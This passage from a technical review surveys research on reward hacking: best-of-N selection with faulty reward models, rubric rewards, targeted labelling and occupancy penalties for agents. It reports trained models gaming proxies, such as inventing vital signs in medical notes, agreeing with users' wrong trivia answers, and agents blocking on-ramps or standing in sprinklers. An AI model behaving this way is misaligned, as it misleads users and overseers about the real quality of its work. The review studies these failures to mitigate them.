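They tested the rule on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Across these settings, correct answers had a higher mean score, and the scores of incorrect answers were often more widely spread. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model that was hacked particularly often, early stopping beat best-of-N and used far fewer samples in the cases where accuracy eventually declined. Where accuracy rose steadily, early stopping did not improve it and could only reduce it.

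The rule's assumption is wrong when the low-scoring, widely spread group contains the correct answers. The rule then stops the search just as more draws would begin to help. Yano and colleagues found that this rarely happens with well-trained reward models, and they added a safeguard against it.

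## Testing whether the top-scored answers are really better

Yano and colleagues' stopping rule relies on an assumption about which group of answers is correct, but a developer with some labelled outputs can check instead. Gui and colleagues developed a test of whether the highest-scoring outputs are better than the average output, and used it to decide where to cap the number of samples.

### What one more draw adds

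As before, Q(u) is the mean true reward at score quantile u, and V(N) is the expected true reward of best-of-N. Gui and colleagues work out how much draw number N + 1 adds. The new draw matters only if it beats the current best, and it then gains or loses the change in Q between the two quantiles. The jump passes over a given quantile u if all N earlier draws lie below u, which has probability u^N, and the new draw lies above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q gives

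V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight u^N (1 − u) is never negative, so if Q never falls, an extra draw cannot lower the expected true reward. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the value of the tenth draw depends mostly on how Q changes near the 90th percentile, and the value of the hundredth draw depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th.

A version of Descartes' rule of signs then shows that V(N) cannot have more turning points than Q. This extends the earlier result for a single-peaked Q, where a developer can stop at the first budget where another draw doesn't help. The limit on turning points also holds exactly for a finite set of labelled outputs. A measured best-of-N curve can't turn down unless the measured true rewards, sorted by score, also turn down somewhere.

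### Independent errors

To find the limit of Q at the highest scores, Gui and colleagues first assume that the score is a bounded true reward plus an independent error. The limit then depends on one number, λ, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. An output with one more unit of true reward needs one unit less error to reach the same extreme score, which makes that score exp(λ) times as likely. Among the top-scoring outputs, true reward therefore follows its reference distribution weighted by exp(λ × true reward).

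This explains the three cases in the first section. For Gaussian errors, λ grows without limit as the score rises, so true reward keeps improving. For Laplace errors of scale b, λ is 1/b, so true reward levels off. For power-law errors, λ falls to zero, so true reward returns to the average. In that case, if any budget beats a random draw, some finite budget must be best.

More generally, if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, V(N) never falls, whatever the true rewards. For any other error density, some pair of possible true rewards makes Q decline somewhere.

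The limits can appear only at large N. If the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails for smaller ν, the advantage over a random draw eventually shrinks like N^(−1/ν). At N = 512, that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30, so an experimenter who stopped there would see no decline for ν = 30.

### Larger errors on bad answers

The result in the Gaussian case depends mostly on the errors being independent of the true reward. If the errors are Gaussian but their standard deviation σ depends on the true reward, the log-probability of an extreme score s is roughly −s²/(2σ²). Apart from its effect on σ, the true reward changes this only through a smaller term proportional to s. The outputs with the largest σ therefore dominate the top of the ranking, however good or bad they are.

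This happens in the previous section's example of two Gaussian groups when the incorrect answers have the more widely spread scores. The odds that an answer is correct are 2.2 to 1 at a score of 2 and 1.5 to 1 at a score of 3. The odds against it are about 8 to 1 at a score of 5 and 60 to 1 at a score of 6. Best-of-N ends up doing far worse than random choice, even though every error is light-tailed.

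Gui and colleagues simulated this with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so that a random draw averages 0. When errors were largest on bad outputs, true reward clearly declined within 512 draws at four of the six noise levels. The largest fall was 1.94, which must have left true reward below the random-draw average of 0, since it cannot have started above 1.73. In one of the declining cases, the reward model still ranked 83% of ordinary pairs correctly. When errors were largest on good outputs, true reward kept rising through all 512 draws.

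A larger grid of 162 simulations crossed nine kinds of error with six noise levels and three distributions of true reward. In the 54 that used evenly spread true rewards, every heavy-tailed error with ν of 6 or less produced a decline, and no Gaussian or Laplace error did. These simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the agreement is mainly a check on the arithmetic. They are more informative about timing, because they show that a better reward model delayed and weakened the decline without removing it. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and shrank the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

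### Faults too rare to see

As the first section explained, a fault confined to the top fraction d of scores has little effect and is hard to detect until the number of draws, N, approaches 1/d. If the fault is in the top 0.1% of scores, the chance that at least one draw lands there is 3% at N = 32 and 63% at N = 1,000.

Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-N curve measured up to some N, another reward model would give almost the same curve up to that point and then return to the average. No experiment can therefore certify a reward model for more draws than were tested. For example, a curve that rises up to 32 draws is no evidence about performance at 1,000.

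### One reward model with four kinds of input

The first test on real models used 256 answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in MATH-500. Four open reward models scored each answer twice, with and without the question. Gui and colleagues did the same for GSM8K. Only one of these 16 combinations, Tulu-3 8B scoring MATH-500 answers without the questions, showed a clear decline.

Two further tests suggested a cause other than the missing question, which had seemed the obvious explanation. In one, the researchers replaced each question with a note that it had been omitted, and in the other they replaced it with a question from a different problem. The table gives differences in percentage points. "Boxed" refers to answers with a marked final result, which the automatic grader looked for.

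| What Tulu saw | Pairwise accuracy | Top 1%: correct, compared with average | Top 1%: boxed, compared with the rest | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | +8.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | −2.6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Question omitted, with a note | 70% | +4.9 | +6.7 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | +2.4 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the fall of 6.0 points is statistically clear. In that condition, the answer also sat where the user's message normally goes, and Gui and colleagues think this layout may have caused the failure. Apparently, a formatting choice that looks harmless can make a usable reward model exploitable when it is used to select answers.

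The fourth column suggests a further explanation. Across all four conditions, the top-scoring answers were correct more often when more of them had a boxed result. Answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens, so some presumably never reached a result. Much of Tulu's value at the top of the ranking may therefore have come from favouring finished answers, as with the typicality penalty of Yu, Wu and Block. Gui and colleagues present these features as descriptions of the top answers, not as causes.

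### Thirteen reward models on public data

For a broader test, they reused benchmark data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). It has 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task, from four language models. The five tasks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, and a program can check every response. Frick and colleagues had mostly dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. They had also already noticed that many reward models over-optimised on the programming task, MBPP Plus.

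Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with all 32, using 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top four were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all on the programming task.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Top four, compared with average | Best N | Loss at N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
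| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Most of these reward models did not fail only at the top of their score range. Four of the six ranked correct and incorrect programs worse than a coin toss, and best-of-N did harm from the second draw. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Starling-7B is also one of the two models whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found consistent with light tails. They had tested it on ordinary chat text rather than code, but the comparison shows that light-tailed scores on one task guarantee little about another.

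The top-scored wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and document it, so a filter for malformed output would not have removed them. However, they were 13 percentage points less likely to include their own examples or checks.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the code. The four responses that the reward model Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. For each of the other five reward models, the top responses also switched between better and worse than average depending on the language model. A developer would have to repeat the test after changing either the reward model or the language model, and no single budget is safe for the whole task.

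### The budget cap and soft selection

Gui and colleagues used the test to set N. They split each combination's prompts into halves and measured the four top-scored answers on one half. If those answers were worse than average, they picked the N from 1 to 32 that worked best on that half and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They compared this rule with soft best-of-N on ranks, choosing λ on the same half they used to pick N.

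| Gain over best-of-32, in percentage points | All 65 combinations | The six with a bad top end |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 9.24 |
| Soft selection | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) | 9.16 |

The brackets are 95% intervals. The two methods are nearly equal where the reward model fails, and the difference between them over all 65 combinations could be chance. Nearly all of the cap's average gain comes from the six bad combinations. The averages also imply that soft selection lost only about 0.2 points on the other 59 by treating reliable scores with caution.

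In the six cases, the best budget was one or two draws, so applying the cap mostly meant no longer using the reward model. A developer with enough labels to discover this could try other methods too. For example, the fitting method behind SLOP can give a reward model a negative weight, which makes a worse-than-chance ranking useful.

### Predicting where a cap helps

Each combination has two halves, so there were 130 tests of the cap. The cap clearly helped in nine, eight of them on the programming task and one on science questions. Gui and colleagues asked which measurements predicted those nine. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a case where the cap helped above one where it did not. A random predictor would have an AUC of 0.5.

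| Predictor | Needs labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four compared with average | yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low pairwise accuracy | yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | no | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Ordinary pairwise accuracy did about as well as the new test. It can miss a fault that affects only the top-scored answers, as the simulations showed, but the reward models that failed here were poor at all score levels. A developer who already had pairwise accuracy for the right task and the right language model would have learned nearly as much from it as from the new test. With only nine positive cases, a real difference between the two could have gone unnoticed.

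Score spread was not a useful predictor, and the interval for its predictive performance includes chance. As the example with two Gaussian groups showed, the overall distribution of scores does not determine whether the top answers are correct. Any method that sets its caution from scores alone must therefore also assume something about which answers score highly, and on these data its level of caution would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

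This is still not a direct test of Best-of-Tails, which Gui and colleagues could not run because they had no known maximum score. They used a different measure of spread and asked whether spread identifies bad combinations of task and reward model, whereas Best-of-Tails varies its caution between prompts. Score shape could be useless for identifying bad combinations and still have some value for deciding how cautious to be on each prompt.

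### Rubrics written from excellent answers

Capping the budget or softening selection leaves the faulty ranking in place, but two recent methods try to correct it among the top-scored answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, does this with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a language model judges an answer to meet.

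They apply the quantile argument to KL-penalised training. If scores are uniform from 0 to 1, the ideal policy weights quantile u by exp(u/β), so at β = 0.1 the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight. They conclude that a reward model most needs to distinguish excellent answers from great ones.

Their formula supports this only in part. If true reward is the chance of beating a random output from the starting model, a perfect reward model gives 90% at β = 0.1. Reversing the order within the top tenth of answers lowers that to 89%, while reversing the order of the other nine-tenths lowers it to 64%. At β = 0.01, where optimisation is much stronger, a perfect reward model gives 99%. Reversing the top tenth lowers that to 91%, and reversing the rest barely changes it. The order at the top therefore matters more as optimisation strengthens, but confusing the best answers with one another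 never lowers true reward much because they are all good, and a large drop requires a bad answer with a top score.

The method refines a rubric in steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a pool of answers, and the current rubric scores them.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, finds what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly.
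4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 points out of 20. Only one said the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After refinement added this criterion and others to the rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on these rewards. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same base model. Like HealthBench, PRBench scores answers against criteria written by experts.

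| Rubric | Health: win rate / HealthBench | Finance: win rate / PRBench | Accuracy on pairs of strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% / 0.300 | 37.2% / 0.269 | 40.3% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% / 0.291 | 39.1% / 0.269 | 42.2% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% / 0.316 | 42.2% / 0.284 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% / 0.335 | 48.9% / 0.296 | 49.2% |
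| Four pairs from varied models | 34.4% / 0.351 | 49.6% / 0.302 | 47.9% |

Better comparison answers produced better rubrics, and scores on the expert benchmarks rose along with the win rate. The benchmark gains matter because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates alone could reflect its preferences. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for both tasks to isolate the effect of the comparison answers. Even the best rubrics identified the right answer in fewer than half of the strong pairs, though ties counted as mistakes.

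An ordinary reward model did not benefit from strong answers in the same way. On health questions, a reward model trained on the base model's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8%, while one trained on Gemini's answers led to only 22.4%, presumably because it learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. The first rubric led to 21.7%, no better than either reward model, so the advantage came from the refinement.

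In longer training runs, quality peaked early and then fell quickly under the simplest rubrics. It held up much longer under the most refined rubrics but eventually declined there too.

### What a better rubric leaves out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for such declines. The first is that the model checking the criteria makes mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the checker newly marked as satisfied but three frontier models all rejected.

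On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak checker but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 with the weak checker and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while with the strong checker they were still rising at the end. Common mistakes included accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

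The second reason is the rubric. Even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't see it preferred the model from before training. Training had made answers more complete, which most of the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Comparing more pairs of excellent answers may not fix this, because one excellent answer rarely contains a serious mistake that the other avoids, and a policy learns to make such mistakes when no criterion forbids them.

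### Labelling the outputs that optimisation favours

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, look for those blunders directly. Suppose an expert can label only a few outputs before training, to correct a language model judge. People usually label ordinary outputs of the starting model, but these will almost never include a fault that occurs only in the top-scored 0.1%. A policy trained against the uncorrected judge concentrates on such faults, so its outputs are a better place to look for them.

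Their method, envelope sampling, goes one step further. It asks how likely each output could become if the judge's scores were somewhat wrong. Let p be an output's probability after training against the current judge with KL penalty β, and suppose that every score may be off by up to M. The best case for one output is that its score should rise by M and all others should fall by M, which multiplies its odds by exp(2M/β). Its highest possible probability is therefore

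p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(−2M/β)).

Dividing these values by their sum gives the envelope distribution, which is sampled to get the outputs for labelling. With M = 0.2 and β = 0.1, an output with p = 90% gets a value of 99.8%, and one with p = 0.1% gets 5.2%. The first output was originally 900 times as likely as the second, but is 19 times as likely under the envelope distribution. The experiments used a variant that limits the variance of the errors as well as their range.

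The theory bounds the loss from training on the corrected judge by the variance of that judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution, multiplied by coverage. Coverage here is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability under the labelled distribution. The envelope makes this ratio as small as possible. The guarantee assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the original judge, which a developer usually can't verify.

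### Invented vital signs and agreement with the user

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote medical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing them. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18 points.

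GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger language model, labelled eight notes in place of the expert, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to fix the disagreements. The table gives the stronger model's quality rating of the trained model's notes, followed by the share of those notes with at least three invented vital signs. The untrained model's notes were rated 0.651, and 1.6% of them had at least three invented vital signs.

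| Source of the eight labelled notes | After 64 training updates | After 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.589 / 15.1% | 0.563 / 19.8% |
| Envelope | 0.666 / 2.1% | 0.658 / 1.0% |
| Model trained against the uncorrected judge | 0.680 / 0.5% | not tested |

The rewritten instructions differed less than these results did. The instructions based on the starting model's labels also discouraged invented readings, but they only reduced or capped the score for vital signs, while the envelope versions set it to zero.

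Envelope labels prevented the hacking, but quality then rose only from 0.651 to 0.658 during training, which is well within the noise. The results come from three random seeds, with a language model in place of physicians.

In the second experiment, a user suggested a wrong answer to each of 58 trivia questions, and the model chose between that answer and the right one. Dandapanthula and colleagues told the judge to reward agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. With 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, the error rate was 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

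Most of this benefit is available without the envelope. Labelling the outputs of the model trained against the uncorrected judge brought the error rate on the trivia questions to 4.8%. It did at least as well as the envelope on the medical notes, where the two methods chose 17 of the same 24 notes. Developers who collect new labels between rounds of training already do something similar.

The envelope had a clear advantage only in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The trained model mainly produced the most overrated one, so labeling its outputs left the other three uncorrected. But rejection sampling from the envelope would have taken about 13 million attempts per accepted output in the smallest version of that simulation. The paper's alternative, which trains a model to produce envelope samples, has so far worked only on problems small enough to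 list every output.

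## Agents trained on hand-written rewards in simulators

An agent that manages traffic or an insulin pump makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situations it meets next, whereas a chatbot's task ends once its answer gets a single score. The agent's proxy reward is often a hand-written formula. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out what form a distance penalty should take for such agents and how strong it needs to be.

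### A proxy that works on ordinary behaviour

In one task, a few self-driving cars share a highway with simulated human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes, and the proxy is mainly for high average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But an agent trained on the proxy alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

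Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this contrast. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r, measured over the pairs of states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than the meaning used so far, because a fall in true reward from its peak doesn't count until it drops below the reference policy's level.

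*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier, much stricter definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets this definition.

A high correlation is easy to achieve by comparison. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is a tenth of the true reward's variance, the correlation r is at least 0.9. But a high correlation, like high pairwise accuracy, is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate on rare behaviour. In the invented example from the first section, r is 0.79, yet best-of-100 does far worse than a single random draw. In the traffic task, human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so such cases barely affect the correlation.

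### Penalising where the agent goes

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less.

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up to large changes in outcomes. Suppose a careless action permanently breaks a machine, and the reference policy takes it 1% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the machine is broken for about half of the discounted time. A policy that takes the action 2% of the time raises this to two-thirds, yet the KL divergence between the policies' actions, averaged over time, is only 0.0013 nats. With probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, broken time rises by the same amount, but the action divergence is ten times smaller.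 The same problem occurred in the glucose task, where a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy produced blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their proof, they fix the penalty first, then choose a task with a long enough horizon to defeat it. They also average the action divergence over time. Summing the KL divergence over steps instead gives a total at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so it can't miss the broken machine, but it can still penalise many harmless changes of action. The two KL penalties are equal in ordinary chatbot training, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

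The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for single outputs carries over to state-action pairs. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, it gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. Training therefore maximises the mean proxy reward minus λ√χ², and the theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

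χ² can't be computed directly in a large simulator, so the training method, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), estimates it with a second network. This network, the discriminator, learns to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. If it is well trained, its log-odds for a pair equal the log of the ratio between the two policies' visits to that pair. ORPO subtracts a multiple of that ratio from the reward at each step and updates the policy with PPO.

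### Results in five tasks

Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues used four other tasks:

- In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In the glucose task, it doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. The true reward reflects their health, and the proxy favours spending less on insulin.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a large one supplies the true reward.
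- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears watered.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five runs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
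| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
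| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every task. Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy mattered more than which divergence it used. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, action penalties left true reward at about the reference level, while occupancy penalties clearly improved it. When the penalty compared state-action pairs, chi-squared beat KL in all four tasks, but by a wide margin only in the tomato task. In the chatbot task, the difference between the two divergences (16.94 against 16.81) is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

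For each result, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best of several penalty strengths. A developer couldn't do that, though occupancy and chi-squared penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths. Two penalised agents beat the last row in the tomato task, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum there, and the row is not a true upper limit.

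### The worst true reward with a given correlation

ORPO optimises a lower bound on the true reward, but not the tightest one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst true reward among all those that have correlation r with the proxy.

They solve for the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation starts by standardising both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and letting a be the new policy's mean proxy reward.

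1. Any true reward with correlation r equals r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × rest, where the rest has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. Under the new policy, the first part averages r × a.
3. Let w be the ratio of new to reference visits. The mean of the rest under the new policy is the reference policy's mean of (w − 1) × rest. The mean square of w − 1 is χ², and the component of w − 1 along the proxy accounts for a² of it. That component has no effect on the rest, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the mean of the rest is at least −√(χ² − a²).

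Together these give

gain in true reward ≥ r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²).

This matches the formula in the paper. Some true reward with correlation r attains the bound, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the true reward. The penalty now applies only to movement that the proxy doesn't account for.

The table compares the two bounds for r = 0.6 and a = 2.

| Chi-squared divergence | ORPO's bound | Exact worst case |
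|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| 20 | −2.63 | −2.00 |

With the same proxy reward, the policy has a guaranteed gain at a divergence of 5 and a possible loss at 8. Both bounds reach zero at χ² = a²/(1 − r²), so the robust version doesn't certify any policy that ORPO's bound misses. But it can rank the certified policies differently. ORPO's bound is 0.83 for a policy with a = 4.5 and χ² = 25, and 0.67 for one with a = 2 and χ² = 4, while the exact worst case is 0.96 for the first and 1.20 for the second.

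The formula also fits the invented example quite well. At two draws it gives the actual gain, 0.059. At six draws it guarantees a gain of 0.059, and the actual gain is 0.104. The guaranteed gain turns negative at 14 draws, and at 100 draws the formula allows a loss of 0.36, while the actual loss is 0.30.

### Testing the robust version

Liu and colleagues trained agents on the same five tasks. Their method had the highest worst-case reward and stayed competitive on proxy and true reward. The high worst-case reward is partly to be expected, because the method optimises for it. They also had to leave out trajectories that reached state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad and no bound applies.

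A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many implausible worst cases, and a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy neglects. This version did best when the true reward used those features, but its advantage shrank when the test included features absent from training.

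Some of the improvement over ORPO came from a better discriminator. In the original code, the discriminator's loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4. Pure guessing gives 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the estimated visit ratio must have been close to 1 nearly everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policy went to places the reference policy never did, so similarity between the two policies doesn't explain the flat loss. Training the discriminator for longer made visits to those places much rarer. These results cast some doubt on what the occupancy penalty was measuring in the original traffic results.

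In their own traffic runs, the discriminator's loss fell below 0.2, which means it could nearly always tell the new policy from the reference policy. Either it had memorised its samples, or the new policy had moved so far from the reference policy that the guarantee was probably weak.

### When r is wrong

The bound depends on r, and measuring r requires true-reward labels on the reference policy's behaviour. In the example with a = 2 and χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain of 0.4 disappears if the real correlation is below 0.45 instead of the assumed 0.6. Setting r too low keeps the policy closer to the reference policy than necessary.

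Liu and colleagues say there is not yet a principled way to choose r. They trained with several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two tasks. This procedure doesn't estimate the real correlation, because for any fixed policy with a positive a, the bound rises with the assumed r whatever the real correlation is.

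To test the effect of misjudging the correlation r, they kept the trained policies fixed and drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The robust policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did best near its training value of r = 0.3 in the traffic task, and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic task, where it had trained at 0.7. At low correlations, all the methods had similar average rewards, and their rewards varied more.

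The low variance is a more useful finding than the average. Averaging over many possible rewards tends to cancel everything except what they share with the proxy, so a high average may largely reflect a high proxy reward. The average can also hide the few rewards under which a policy does terribly.

### When no penalty strength reaches the best policy

A penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also rule out the best policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) with three policies per task: a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the proxy, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by proxy return − λ × distance and asked whether any penalty weight λ gives the oracle the highest score.

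Suppose the proxy returns are 5 for the reference policy, 8 for the oracle and 20 for the hack, and that the oracle is at distance 2 from the reference policy and the hack at distance 6. With the penalty, the oracle scores higher than the reference policy only if λ is below (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, and higher than the hack only if λ is above (20 − 8)/(6 − 2) = 3, so no λ makes the oracle score highest. If the hack were at distance 14, any λ between 1 and 1.5 would work. The penalty can therefore make the oracle score highest only when hacking takes the agent much further from the reference policy than real improvement does.

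Opryshko and colleagues used four small grid tasks. In Box Moving, a faulty cell gives a bonus for behaviour that moves the box the wrong way. In Absent Supervisor, taking a forbidden shortcut reduces reward only when a supervisor is present. Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered plant, and Rocks and Diamonds has a switch that makes worthless rocks earn more reward than diamonds. The table gives the share of ten training seeds for which some value of λ worked. The rows differ in how the researchers turned each agent's value estimates into action probabilities.

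| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action 95% of the time, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action 95% of the time, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A workable λ existed in about a quarter of cases, and never in Rocks and Diamonds. (The appendix prints one of its inequalities the wrong way round. With the printed version nearly any small λ would pass, so the many zeros suggest that the calculation used the right one.)

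This is good evidence that the oracle often cannot be reached, but not that the penalty is useless. Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and never trained an agent with the penalty. Such an agent could learn a fourth policy that beats the reference policy without hacking, as happened in most of Laidlaw's tasks. The results also depend heavily on how the policies were built. Absent Supervisor drops from 100% to 40% when only the action rule changes. In Laidlaw's version of the tomato task, the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs did better than training on the true reward. The two studies used different procedures to produce their reference policies, which may explain the disagreement.

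Their own method uses no distance penalty. For each new experience whose reward is surprising, it simulates further training with and without that experience and scores both resulting policies with the agent's current reward and value estimates. It keeps the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the one trained without it. The method came close to the oracle in all four grid tasks and in three simulated movement tasks.

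This method needs trusted data instead of a trusted policy. For the grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected the data in copies of the environment with the hack removed. In Tomato Watering, the method also needed a model of the world unaffected by the bucket. In five of the seven tasks, freezing a reward model fitted to the clean data did as well as the oracle, so the data provided much of the protection. Opryshko and colleagues note that the method would not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw that the reward model had already learned to reward.

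### What the reference policy has to provide

All the guarantees for occupancy penalties are relative to the reference policy. A positive bound means that the trained policy is better than the reference, so it guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the reference is itself nearly optimal. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the reference policy was much further from the best known result, even the best penalty achieved only 21%.

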